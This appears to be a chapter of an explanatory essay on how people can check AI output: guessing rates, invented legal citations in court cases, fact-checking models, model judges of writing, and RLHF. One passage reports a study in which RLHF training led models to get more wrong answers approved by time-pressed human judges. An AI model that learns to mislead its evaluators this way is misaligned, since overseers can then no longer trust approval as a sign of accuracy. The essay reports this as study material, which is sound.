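Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, takes the questions that a model fails to answer correctly and measures the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

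A rate of 59% means that the model guesses on 59% of the questions it doesn't know the answer to, not that 59% of its answers are wrong. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and the first guesses on 59% of the remaining 40 while the second guesses on 4%.

| | Guesses on 59% | Guesses on 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 24 | 2 |
| "I don't know" | 16 | 38 |
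| Wrong among the answers given | 28% | 3% |

The two models know the same amount, but a user can rely far more on the second one's answers. Like a blank field on a receipt, "I don't know" shows her what she has to look up. The firm's questions are hard, so models will make fewer errors on everyday ones. But the differences between models are large enough to matter when someone is choosing one for work she can't easily check.

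### Invented cases in court

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, which a judge or an opposing lawyer can look up. In the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes the judge's remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

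The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about AI hallucinations in legal filings. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented content, so the count leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed. Most of the cases, as Hicks points out, involve people representing themselves, who often use AI because they can't get a lawyer.

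The number of cases per quarter seems to be falling, though late additions could account for some of the drop. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. The recent figures will probably grow, however, because Charlotin seems to have added more than 200 older cases since late December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a total of 712 at that time, while Robert's quarterly figures leave 944 cases from before 2026.

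Charlotin's database also lists a prosecutor and a judge as having used AI in *Payne v. State*, which the Supreme Court of Georgia decided in May 2026. The material included two invented cases and misrepresented two others. The Supreme Court threw out the lower court's order and sent the case back. The penalties included a six-month ban on appearing before the Supreme Court.

In England, a prosecutor reviewing whether to continue a case against a child referred three times to a 2024 decision, *R v J*. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that both sides later agreed *R v J* didn't exist. The High Court didn't explain how the citation arose. *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports the Guardian's understanding that it came from an AI answer to an internet search. A more senior prosecutor confirmed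 the prosecutor's decision within a week. Nobody seems to have noticed the error until October, more than five months later, when the child's lawyers received the written record.

The prosecutor said she had meant a real decision from 2009. The child's lawyers replied that her legal principles weren't in that decision either, and that some of them were wrong in law. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but found nothing wrong with the principles, so the error didn't change the outcome. The court accepted claims that had a fake source, the reverse of the electricity-invoice paper, which had a real source for a wrong claim. Nobody disputed that *R v J* was fictitious, but it took a court hearing to settle whether the principles were right.

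Looking up a case usually takes a couple of minutes, which costs about $10 if a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour. Among the 50 most recent decisions in an early May 2026 copy of Charlotin's database, the fines and costs in dollars ranged from $1,000 to $17,200. Suppose a fake citation costs the lawyer $10,000 in penalties and lost work, and looking it up always exposes it. Under the earlier rule, the check is then worth making if more than one citation in a thousand is fake, so the check that the lawyers in these cases skipped was very likely worth its cost.

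Some people skip checking citations because they believe the software has already done it. Brinsa, in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who thought her AI tool was connected to Westlaw, a legal database, and checked its own citations. It didn't, and nonexistent authorities appeared across eight court filings. A case in Delaware suggests that better training might not be enough to prevent this kind of mistake.

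### Real cases with false descriptions

In November 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 over a brief that attributed invented quotations to real cases. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and that the firm had trained more than 200 employees. When he learned that the quotations didn't exist, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases, which nobody could have fixed without reading the decisions.

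Charlotin's database separates invented material from false quotations and misrepresented cases. Of those 50 decisions from the May copy, 42 involved something invented, six involved only false quotations or misrepresentations, and two gave no category. These counts don't measure how often AI tools make each kind of error, because misrepresentations are more likely to go unnoticed and never reach the database. A judge can find out in minutes that a case doesn't exist, but to find a misrepresentation, someone has to read the decision and compare it with the argument. Even then, a lawyer and a judge may disagree about whether the description was fair.

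If AI tools now invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, the number of court decisions about AI errors could fall faster than the number of errors. A new court rule quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) requires filers to verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". They can quickly check that an authority exists, but they have to read it to check properly that it is cited accurately.

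### What automatic checkers can catch

A program can check whether a case exists by looking it up in a database of court records. Free Law Project, which published Hicks's guide, offers free tools for checking AI's legal work against such records. A lookup takes almost no time, so a court could in principle run one on every filing. A person would still need to review any case the program couldn't find, because no database holds every decision. Charlotin has also built a checker and offers demonstrations of it, so he has some stake in the problem, though he plays down its size.

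Looking up the citations would have caught *R v J*, but not the Delaware brief's account of its cases or the claim about automated data entry. Finding those errors requires comparing each claim with its source.

Another approach is to have the AI tool search real documents before it writes. This makes invented sources less likely, but the tool may still describe sources incorrectly. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools of this kind gave false information 17% to 33% of the time. Newer tools may do better, but three of the 50 decisions in Charlotin's May list name commercial legal research products, and all three involved invented cases. Those products may not have invented the cases, since a lawyer may have used another tool as well or blamed the wrong one.

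A second language model can compare each claim with its source. This is likely to work better for added or altered content than for omissions, as it did with medical notes. If the bookkeeper gives a model Lee's report and the sentence about Northport, the model has a good chance of detecting that the 18% applies only to the morning rush hour. But it can't find the ring-road count, because the report doesn't mention it.

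A model can also check a claim from memory, without a source. This can help because models often recognise a fact that they can't recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tested this in *The Future of Facts* by training eight small models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to confirm a cure before they could name it. After further training on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to name the cure much faster than the ability to confirm it.

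Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern in larger commercial models, using real events. They asked GPT 5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, and it gave the right score half the time. It did better at judging scores they proposed, accepting 80% of the correct ones and rejecting 88% of the wrong ones. If two people disagree about a score and one of them is right, the model will on average accept only the right score 70% of the time and only the wrong score 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it will accept both or neither.

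Whether such a checker is useful depends on how many of the claims it sees are wrong. Let α be the share of false claims, A the share of true claims it accepts and R the share of false claims it rejects. Its accuracy is

V = (1 − α) × A + α × R.

Davidson and colleagues subtract the accuracy of a checker that always gives the more common answer:

V′ = V − max(α, 1 − α).

V′ counts a false alarm as just as bad as a missed error, even though in the earlier example a missed error cost $40 and looking into a claim cost $3.33. If 3% of claims are false, approving everything is right 97% of the time. A checker with GPT 5.4's basketball rates would be right only 80% of the time, so its V′ is −0.17, which makes it look worse than approving everything.

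At those prices, using the checker to choose which claims a person checks could save money. The example below ignores the small cost of running the model and again assumes that the person catches 90% of the errors in the claims she checks.

| Per 1,000 claims, 30 of them false | No check | Person checks flagged claims | Person checks every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims she checks | 0 | 220 | 1,000 |
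| Cost of checking | $0 | $735 | $3,333 |
| False claims left | 30 | 6 | 3 |
| Repairs and losses | $1,200 | $261 | $133.50 |
| Total | $1,200 | $996 | $3,467 |

About 12% of the flagged claims are false. That is above the 9.4% threshold at which checking becomes worthwhile, so the flagged claims are worth checking even though checking every claim wasn't. The benefit is modest and depends on the checker rejecting most of the false claims. If it rejected fewer than about two thirds of them, checking the flagged claims would no longer be worthwhile.

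It could easily fall below that, because if the same model wrote the claims, the false ones are probably ones it would accept as true. Using a model from another company would help only partly. Davidson and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Google's models were wrong together on stock-market prices more than twice as often as chance would predict. Asking the models to reason for longer didn't make them better checkers overall, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements.

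Models are particularly weak at checking facts that change. When the researchers trained their small models on a new answer to replace an old one, the models gave the new answer but still accepted both as correct. Larger models had a milder form of this problem with weekly music charts. They were more likely to accept the wrong song if it had held the same position a week earlier. A model checking from memory might similarly accept both the old pope and the new one, so it should have a current source for anything that may have changed.

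Missing contrary evidence is harder to catch, because an answer that leaves it out contains no false claim to flag. The bookkeeper could instead ask a second model to search for studies that contradict the essay. If it returns the ring-road count, she can open the link and confirm it in a few minutes. If it returns nothing, either no such evidence exists or the model missed it, and she would have to search herself to find out.

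## Essays, stories and advice with no answer key

After the bookkeeper checks every source her essay cites, she knows whether its facts are right but not whether the essay is good. Someone has to read it to judge that, and careful readers often disagree. Researchers have measured how much they disagree and how well a language model can judge in their place.

### What she can check in one paragraph

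Suppose the draft includes this paragraph about an invented city:

*Nobody likes paying for a road that used to be free. But drivers in Easthaven already pay for theirs, in the nine minutes they lose in an average queue, and a charge would only change the currency. When the council surveyed 1,200 residents last year, 54% said they would accept one. The others may come round once they can hear the birds.*

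| Question | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Is it under 80 words? | A word count (it has 62) |
| Is the spelling right? | A dictionary |
| Did 54% of 1,200 residents say yes? | The council's report |
| Does the survey deserve a quarter of the paragraph? | Nothing she can look up |
| Is "change the currency" original? | A search finds earlier uses, but not whether readers are tired of them |
| Does it persuade for good reasons? | A poll shows whether it persuades, but not whether it should |

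The claim that a charge "would only change the currency" falls somewhere in between. A nurse and a lawyer lose the same nine minutes in a queue, but a $10 charge takes a larger share of the nurse's pay, so it would also burden the nurse more than the lawyer. The bookkeeper will see this as soon as someone points it out, but she still has to decide whether it is a serious flaw or an unfair reading of a quip.

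A program can score originality, but the score may not match readers' judgments. The Creativity Index looks for phrases of five or more words that already appear in a huge collection of web text, and gives a higher score the fewer it finds, so a string of random words would score very well. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, computed the index for 200 short stories. It had almost no relation to how creative human readers found them, with a correlation of 0.07 on a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one.

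It is easy to measure whether an essay persuades readers, but hard to judge whether it gives them good reasons. An essay supporting a charge meant to shorten queues might persuade a reader by citing a survey that makes the charge sound popular, though its popularity is no evidence that it would shorten them.

### How researchers measure writing quality

The simplest method is to have experts rate each text, say from 1 to 5. But one expert may give a text a 3 and another a 4, even if both would rank the texts in the same order. In a paired comparison, the reader avoids this problem by choosing the better of two texts, but the choice doesn't show whether both are bad. A scoring guide replaces the overall verdict with narrower questions, such as whether the essay answers the best argument against it. With any of these methods, a researcher can replace the human reader with a *model judge*, a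 language model that grades language model output.

Scoring guides tell readers what to look for, which should make their scores more consistent, but they cover only qualities that someone can put into words. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, tested how well one language model can convey a criterion to another. One model labelled a set of texts according to a criterion, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model, shown only the texts and labels, tried to state the criterion. The first model then applied that wording to new texts, and the researchers checked whether the labels still matched.

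Researchers tried about 1,200 criteria. Those that depend on a small part of the text, such as a surprise ending, worked well. Those that depend on the whole text, such as whether a story's imaginary world is coherent, might work with stronger models. Others, such as "comic voice", seemed to have a limit that stronger models wouldn't overcome, yet people showed moderate to high agreement on 76% of these. A scoring guide written for a model judge may therefore miss qualities that human readers recognise and largely agree on.

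### Professional writers against AI

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared AI and human writing in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes, nearly all of whom had a master's degree in the subject or were studying for one. Each writer produced passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors from a list of 50 that included Margaret Atwood and Kazuo Ishiguro. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions, with twenty sample passages and a detailed description of what should happen in the new passage.

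Two groups then compared pairs of passages, one by a human and one by an AI, without knowing which was which. One group was the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the other was 516 college-educated people recruited online. The researchers repeated the comparison after *fine-tuning* GPT-4o (training it further) on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time.

The paper reports its results as odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger than they were. For writing quality, the trained writers' odds ratio was 0.13, which the paper describes as roughly an eight-fold preference for human text. But this figure divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. When there are only two options, each of these is the inverse of the other. If *p* is the chance that a reader picks the AI passage,

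odds ratio = (*p* / (1 − *p*))².

An odds ratio of 0.13 then means that the writers picked the AI passage over the human one about 27% of the time. The formula also reproduces the paper's shares for the fine-tuned model.

| Which passage is better written? | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Picked AI, ordinary prompting | 27% | 57% |
| Agreement with one another (kappa) | 0.41 | 0.08 |
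| Picked AI, after fine-tuning | 58% | 70% |
| Agreement with one another (kappa) | 0.67 | 0.12 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If both answers are equally common, the trained writers' kappa of 0.41 means that two of them agree about 70% of the time. The general readers' 0.08 means 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The trained writers therefore shared a standard to a fair extent, while the general readers hardly did. Kappa alone can't tell us whether the general readers' tastes really differ that much or some of them read carelessly.

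In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) examined the reasons 28 expert judges and 131 lay judges gave for their preferences. Lay judges mostly wrote about flow, organisation and clarity, and often preferred a passage because it was easier to follow. Experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure. Two careful readers can therefore prefer different passages because one wants easy reading and the other wants a distinctive voice.

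This paper reports that experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and AI writing in 62% after it. Three experts judged each pair and the majority decided, which probably explains why the preferences look stronger than those of individual writers. The experiment appears to be the same one as in the first paper, so this paper doesn't independently confirm that paper's results. It adds interviews with 21 of the writers, held after they learned that they had sometimes preferred the AI passage. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing.

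Fine-tuning seems to have worked partly by removing features that make AI text recognizable. A detection program flagged 97% of the ordinary AI passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the trained writers were much less likely to choose passages that the program flagged more strongly, and clichés and similar features explained about a sixth of that effect. The effect was far weaker among general readers.

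These results have limits for the bookkeeper. The passages were short, the instructions supplied the content, and the human writers were imitating someone else, so the study tested style much more than invention or argument. The models date from 2024, and current ones may write better without fine-tuning. Still, the study shows that a reported reader preference is incomplete unless the researchers say which readers they asked.

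### How closely model judges match experts

Expert readers are expensive. Chakrabarty and Dhillon paid participants $75 for every ten pairs they compared for quality. A model judge costs far less, so researchers want to know how often it agrees with the experts.

An early test of AI models as judges of writing went badly. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, combined five collections of paired texts, with 4,729 judgements in all, and had models pick the better text in each pair. Random guessing would match the human choice half the time. GPT-4o matched it 41% of the time, and o3, a later OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, matched it 64% of the time. The researchers also trained a much smaller model as a judge on 1,000 AI-written paragraphs and expert writers' edited versions of them, and it matched the human choice 74% of the time.

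One of the five collections accounts for much of that lead. It pairs human texts with AI texts. A program that only detects AI writing got a perfect score on it, so the human text seems to have been the right answer every time. The small judge got 99.8% there, o3 got 68%, and GPT-4o, which nearly always chose the AI text, got 7.5%. Averaged over the other four collections, the small judge scores 68%, o3 63% and GPT-4o 49%. The small judge also did no better than chance on the one collection that members of the public had judged. It had learned from experts' edits, and the public's preferences were apparently different.

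Stronger models have since come much closer to experts' judgments, at least on research writing. *InsightPro* (2026) had three experts score 72 AI-generated research ideas on qualities such as novelty and importance. The experts' scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with one another, and GPT-6 Astra's had a correlation of 0.59 with theirs. A much smaller model's correlation with the experts was 0.43. Soundness, meaning whether the idea would hold up, matters most to someone deciding whether to spend a year on an idea, but it was the quality on which experts and AI judges agreed least.

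*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had five experts compare each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. One expert agreed with another 58% of the time, while the model judge agreed with an expert 68% of the time. Because there were only 50 human judgements, the judge's true rate could be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

A judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with one another without being better at judging than they are. Suppose five experts split four to one on every pair of responses. Two experts chosen at random will agree 60% of the time, while a judge that always sides with the majority will agree with a randomly chosen expert 80% of the time. The judge's rate is higher because it is never in the minority. If all five experts overlook the same weakness, the judge can overlook it too and still get a high score.

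A model judge can still be a better substitute for experts than members of the public. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared two open models with paid online workers who rated the same summaries. On coherence, consistency and relevance, both models agreed with experts far more than the workers did. On fluency, both the models and the workers agreed with experts less than chance would predict. A judge that agrees with experts on one quality may therefore disagree with them on another.

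Results were much worse for the stories that Tutone and colleagues studied. Half came from a Reddit writing forum and half from five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers collected 441 sets of ratings from 115 people and compared them with the scores of one AI judge, Llama 3.3. On the human-written stories, the rank correlation between the judge's scores and the readers' scores was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

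Some of that mismatch comes from noise in the readers' ratings. Each story had only 2.2 human ratings on average, and averages that noisy would correlate weakly with even an excellent judge. Llama 3.3 is also an old model, and the researchers acknowledge that newer commercial models might do better. Their result is a good reason to distrust Llama 3.3 as a judge of stories, but GPT-6 Astra could be considerably better.

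### What model judges favour

Llama 3.3 gave all 100 AI stories 5 out of 5 for creativity and gave the human stories an average of 4.90. Human readers saw almost no difference, giving the AI stories 3.27 and the human ones 3.16. Llama wasn't told who had written each story, so the difference in its scores must have come from the text. Models often favour AI writing in this way. Researchers call this self-preference, although here Llama also favoured stories by other companies' models.

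The human readers' scores also call for caution. Over 90% of these readers were native Italian speakers, who could choose to read in English or Italian, and Gemini had translated the human stories into Italian. Many may therefore have compared AI stories with AI translations of human ones, which could have hidden some of the difference.

Model judges also tend to favour longer text. Longer answers often contain more, so this preference isn't always a mistake, but a judge may also reward padding. Tutone and colleagues didn't test this directly, but they found that the judge's creativity scores followed its scores for elaboration, the amount of detail and development, more closely than its scores for any other quality. The human readers' creativity scores were most closely related to qualities such as novelty, originality and surprise.

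The bookkeeper can test a judge for this bias by adding two sentences to the Easthaven paragraph that repeat its point in other words, then asking for a new score. If the score goes up, the judge is rewarding length. When comparing two texts, she should also show them in both orders, because some judges tend to pick the first one. These tests take almost no effort, but they detect only the biases she thinks to look for.

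### Training on human approval

Developers can't train a model to write essays by scoring its output against an answer key, as they can with receipt fields or code. They often use people's preferences instead, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request.
2. A person picks the better one.
3. A second model learns from many such choices to predict which answers people will prefer.
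4. Training makes the first model more likely to write answers with a high predicted score.

Asking people which of two versions they prefer works well for tone and clarity, which they can judge by reading, but less well for anything they would have to look up. One version of the Easthaven paragraph might include an invented survey result while the other mentions no survey. Suppose people prefer the version with the survey 70% of the time, unless they find out that the result is false, in which case they always reject it. If they look up the survey in one comparison out of ten, the false version still wins 63% of the time. They would have to look it up in about 29% of comparisons for the two versions to win equally often.

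*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested whether this happens in practice. People had three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about a long text, or its solutions to programming problems. They approved more of the model's answers after it was trained with RLHF, but the answers weren't right more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

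The researchers then rewarded the model only for correct answers. Its accuracy improved, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading questions, the training didn't reward better explanations, and people who found the explanations unconvincing often answered that they were unsure.

Those models are now old, and the judges were short of time, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current models mislead people. But the researchers could tell that higher approval did not mean higher accuracy because both tasks had an answer key. If the same thing happened with essays, approval ratings would rise and nobody would have an accuracy score to compare them with.

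Approval also depends on who is judging. The general readers in Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon's study slightly preferred the ordinary AI passages that trained writers mostly rejected. Training a model on general readers' choices may be the right commercial decision, but it will produce prose that suits those readers rather than the trained writers.

One alternative is to train a judge on the edits experts make to a text instead of on which text they prefer. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, a judge trained this way chose the best of 20 revisions of each draft. Nine professional writers then ranked that revision, a random revision and the original draft from 1 (best) to 3. The judge's choice had an average rank of 1.58, the random revision 2.09 and the draft 2.26. When two versions were within half a point of each other on the judge's ten-point scale, an individual writer preferred the higher-scoring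 one only 55% of the time. When the gap was more than three points, this rose to 80%. Such scores can therefore identify clear improvements, but they are little help in choosing between versions with similar scores.

Developers can also use a scoring guide as a reward, with a model judge scoring each answer against every line of the guide. This would help with the Easthaven survey if one line deducted points for any figure without a source, though someone would still have to open the source. The guide also gives the model a list of criteria to meet, and an essay can state its position early, answer an objection and cite every figure, yet still be dull. Spangher and colleagues add that even if a judge interprets a criterion correctly, the model in training may not learn that criterion from the scores. If "comic voice" is as hard to pass on as their results suggest, a model may not learn it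 even when rewarded for it.

### Do models lag on open-ended work?

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks, which they discuss while arguing about whether AI can automate AI research. They object that most tests of this use easily verified tasks, on which models have improved fastest, so they plan to run regular tests on long, messy projects. Their evidence so far is that expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. Reviewers reject many human papers too, but "unambiguously" suggests that these weren't close to being accepted. Kapoor and colleagues will need results from later rounds to show that the gap is growing, since one round can only show that it exists.

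Majumdar compares top scores across published benchmarks for code, maths, question answering and writing. He adds seven writing benchmarks to an existing collection and calculates how far the five best models have bunched together on each one. With *s*₁ as the best score, *s*₅ as the fifth best and *n* as the number of test items, the saturation index is

S = exp(−R²), where R = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*].

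An index near 1 means that the test can no longer separate the leading models. The index is high on all but one of the writing benchmarks, but the top writing scores are mostly well below the near-perfect scores on the maths benchmarks where models have converged. Majumdar attributes this difference to uncertainty that no model can remove.

This comparison needs care for two reasons. First, the index depends heavily on the size of the test. If the best model scores 80% and the fifth 75%, the index is 0.93 with 100 items but only 0.49 with 10,000, so a small benchmark can look saturated when it is just imprecise. Second, the top score depends on the judge. A score of 80% on a maths test means that the model got a fifth of the problems wrong, but on a writing test it may mean only that the judge rarely gives full marks. With Llama 3.3 as the judge, the AI stories in Tutone and colleagues' study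 would have reached 100% for creativity, but that wouldn't mean the stories were perfect.

The best evidence against a widening gap comes from the *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced in October 2025. The benchmark gives AI agents real freelance projects, and human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as what a professional delivered. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%.

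That is very fast progress on work that no program can mark. Many of the older verifiable benchmarks have little room left above current scores, so the gap in scores between the two kinds of test has probably narrowed. But the judges of a freelance project have the client's brief and a professional's version to compare with the AI's, which is much more than the bookkeeper has when she reads her essay. The index is also a poor guide to prose because its projects include product design, architecture and animation.

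Models still lag behind professionals on open-ended work, and even the best one does at least as well as the professional on only 41% of projects. The evidence that models are falling further behind is weak. But a client can't tell in advance which projects will be good enough, so she has to inspect them all, and for an architectural plan she may need an architect to do it.

### When the user's own intention is the standard

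All of this may seem beside the point to someone who just wants an email. Suppose a woman asks a model to tell her friend Sam that she can't come to dinner, and it writes:

*Hi Sam, I'm so sorry but I can't make Friday after all, as Mum is visiting. Could we do the week after?*

A woman who asks an AI to draft an email can judge the draft in five seconds, without experts, scoring guides or an answer key. If it wrongly says Thursday or leaves out her mother's visit, she will notice, because she knows what she wanted to say. Thousands of other emails would have done just as well, but that doesn't make this one harder to check.

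The objection is right, and prose is not always harder to check than data. A short email can be quicker to check than one field in a 300-page filing. Majumdar's theory allows for this because it counts a user's style preferences as information she could give the model, unlike matters of taste with no fixed answer. She can check the email against the message she already had in mind.

It works because the email is short, she knows every fact in it, and its purpose is her own. The other three requests in this table each lack at least one of these advantages:

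| Request | What she can judge by reading | What she can't |
|---|---|---|
| Email to Sam | The day, the reason, the tone | How Sam will take it |
| Letter demanding a deposit back from a landlord | Whether it sounds firm | Whether the legal deadline is right |
| Forty-page report on her own department | Any page she reads closely | Whether page 31 contradicts page 4 |
| Pension advice for a colleague | Whether it is clear | Whether it suits the colleague |

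A tenant who asks an AI to write a letter to her landlord may not know enough about the law to judge the result. She knows she wants her money, but not whether the landlord legally has 14 days or 30 to pay it. A confident tone will please her whether or not the letter gives the right deadline. Her approval is good evidence that the letter expresses her annoyance, but not that it will work.

The report is hard to check because it is long. She knows the department and could correct any single sentence, but reading forty pages closely takes more than an hour, and she has to remember the early pages while she reads the late ones. Majumdar describes a similar contrast between code and poetry. A program can check brackets and grammar in code as the model writes it, because whether a line is correct depends mostly on the text nearby. Whether a line suits a poem depends on the whole poem, including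 lines the model hasn't written yet. A report falls somewhere between code and poetry.

The pension advice may be short, and she may even know the subject, but her colleague bears the consequences. If it leads him to retire two years too early, she loses nothing. The earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile compares the loss from an error with the effort of checking, but here the loss is his and the effort is hers. Similarly, the writer of a newsletter, a school lesson or a notice about redundancies can be satisfied with a text that harms its readers.

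Even when the purpose is her own, the bookkeeper who asked for an essay on charging drivers may not have decided what she thinks before she reads the draft. She may never have considered whether a charge "would only change the currency", but the phrase is neat, and after reading it she may feel that she had meant it all along. If her intention came from the draft, she can't use it as an independent standard for judging the draft.

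She can guard against this by writing down her main points before she asks for the essay. Suppose she lists three: the queues are getting longer, the buses need money, and people on low pay should get a discount. She can then look for each one in the draft, as she would look for the date and total on a receipt. The Easthaven paragraph mentions the queues but neither the buses nor the discount. If the rest of the essay leaves them out too, she can ask for them to be added.
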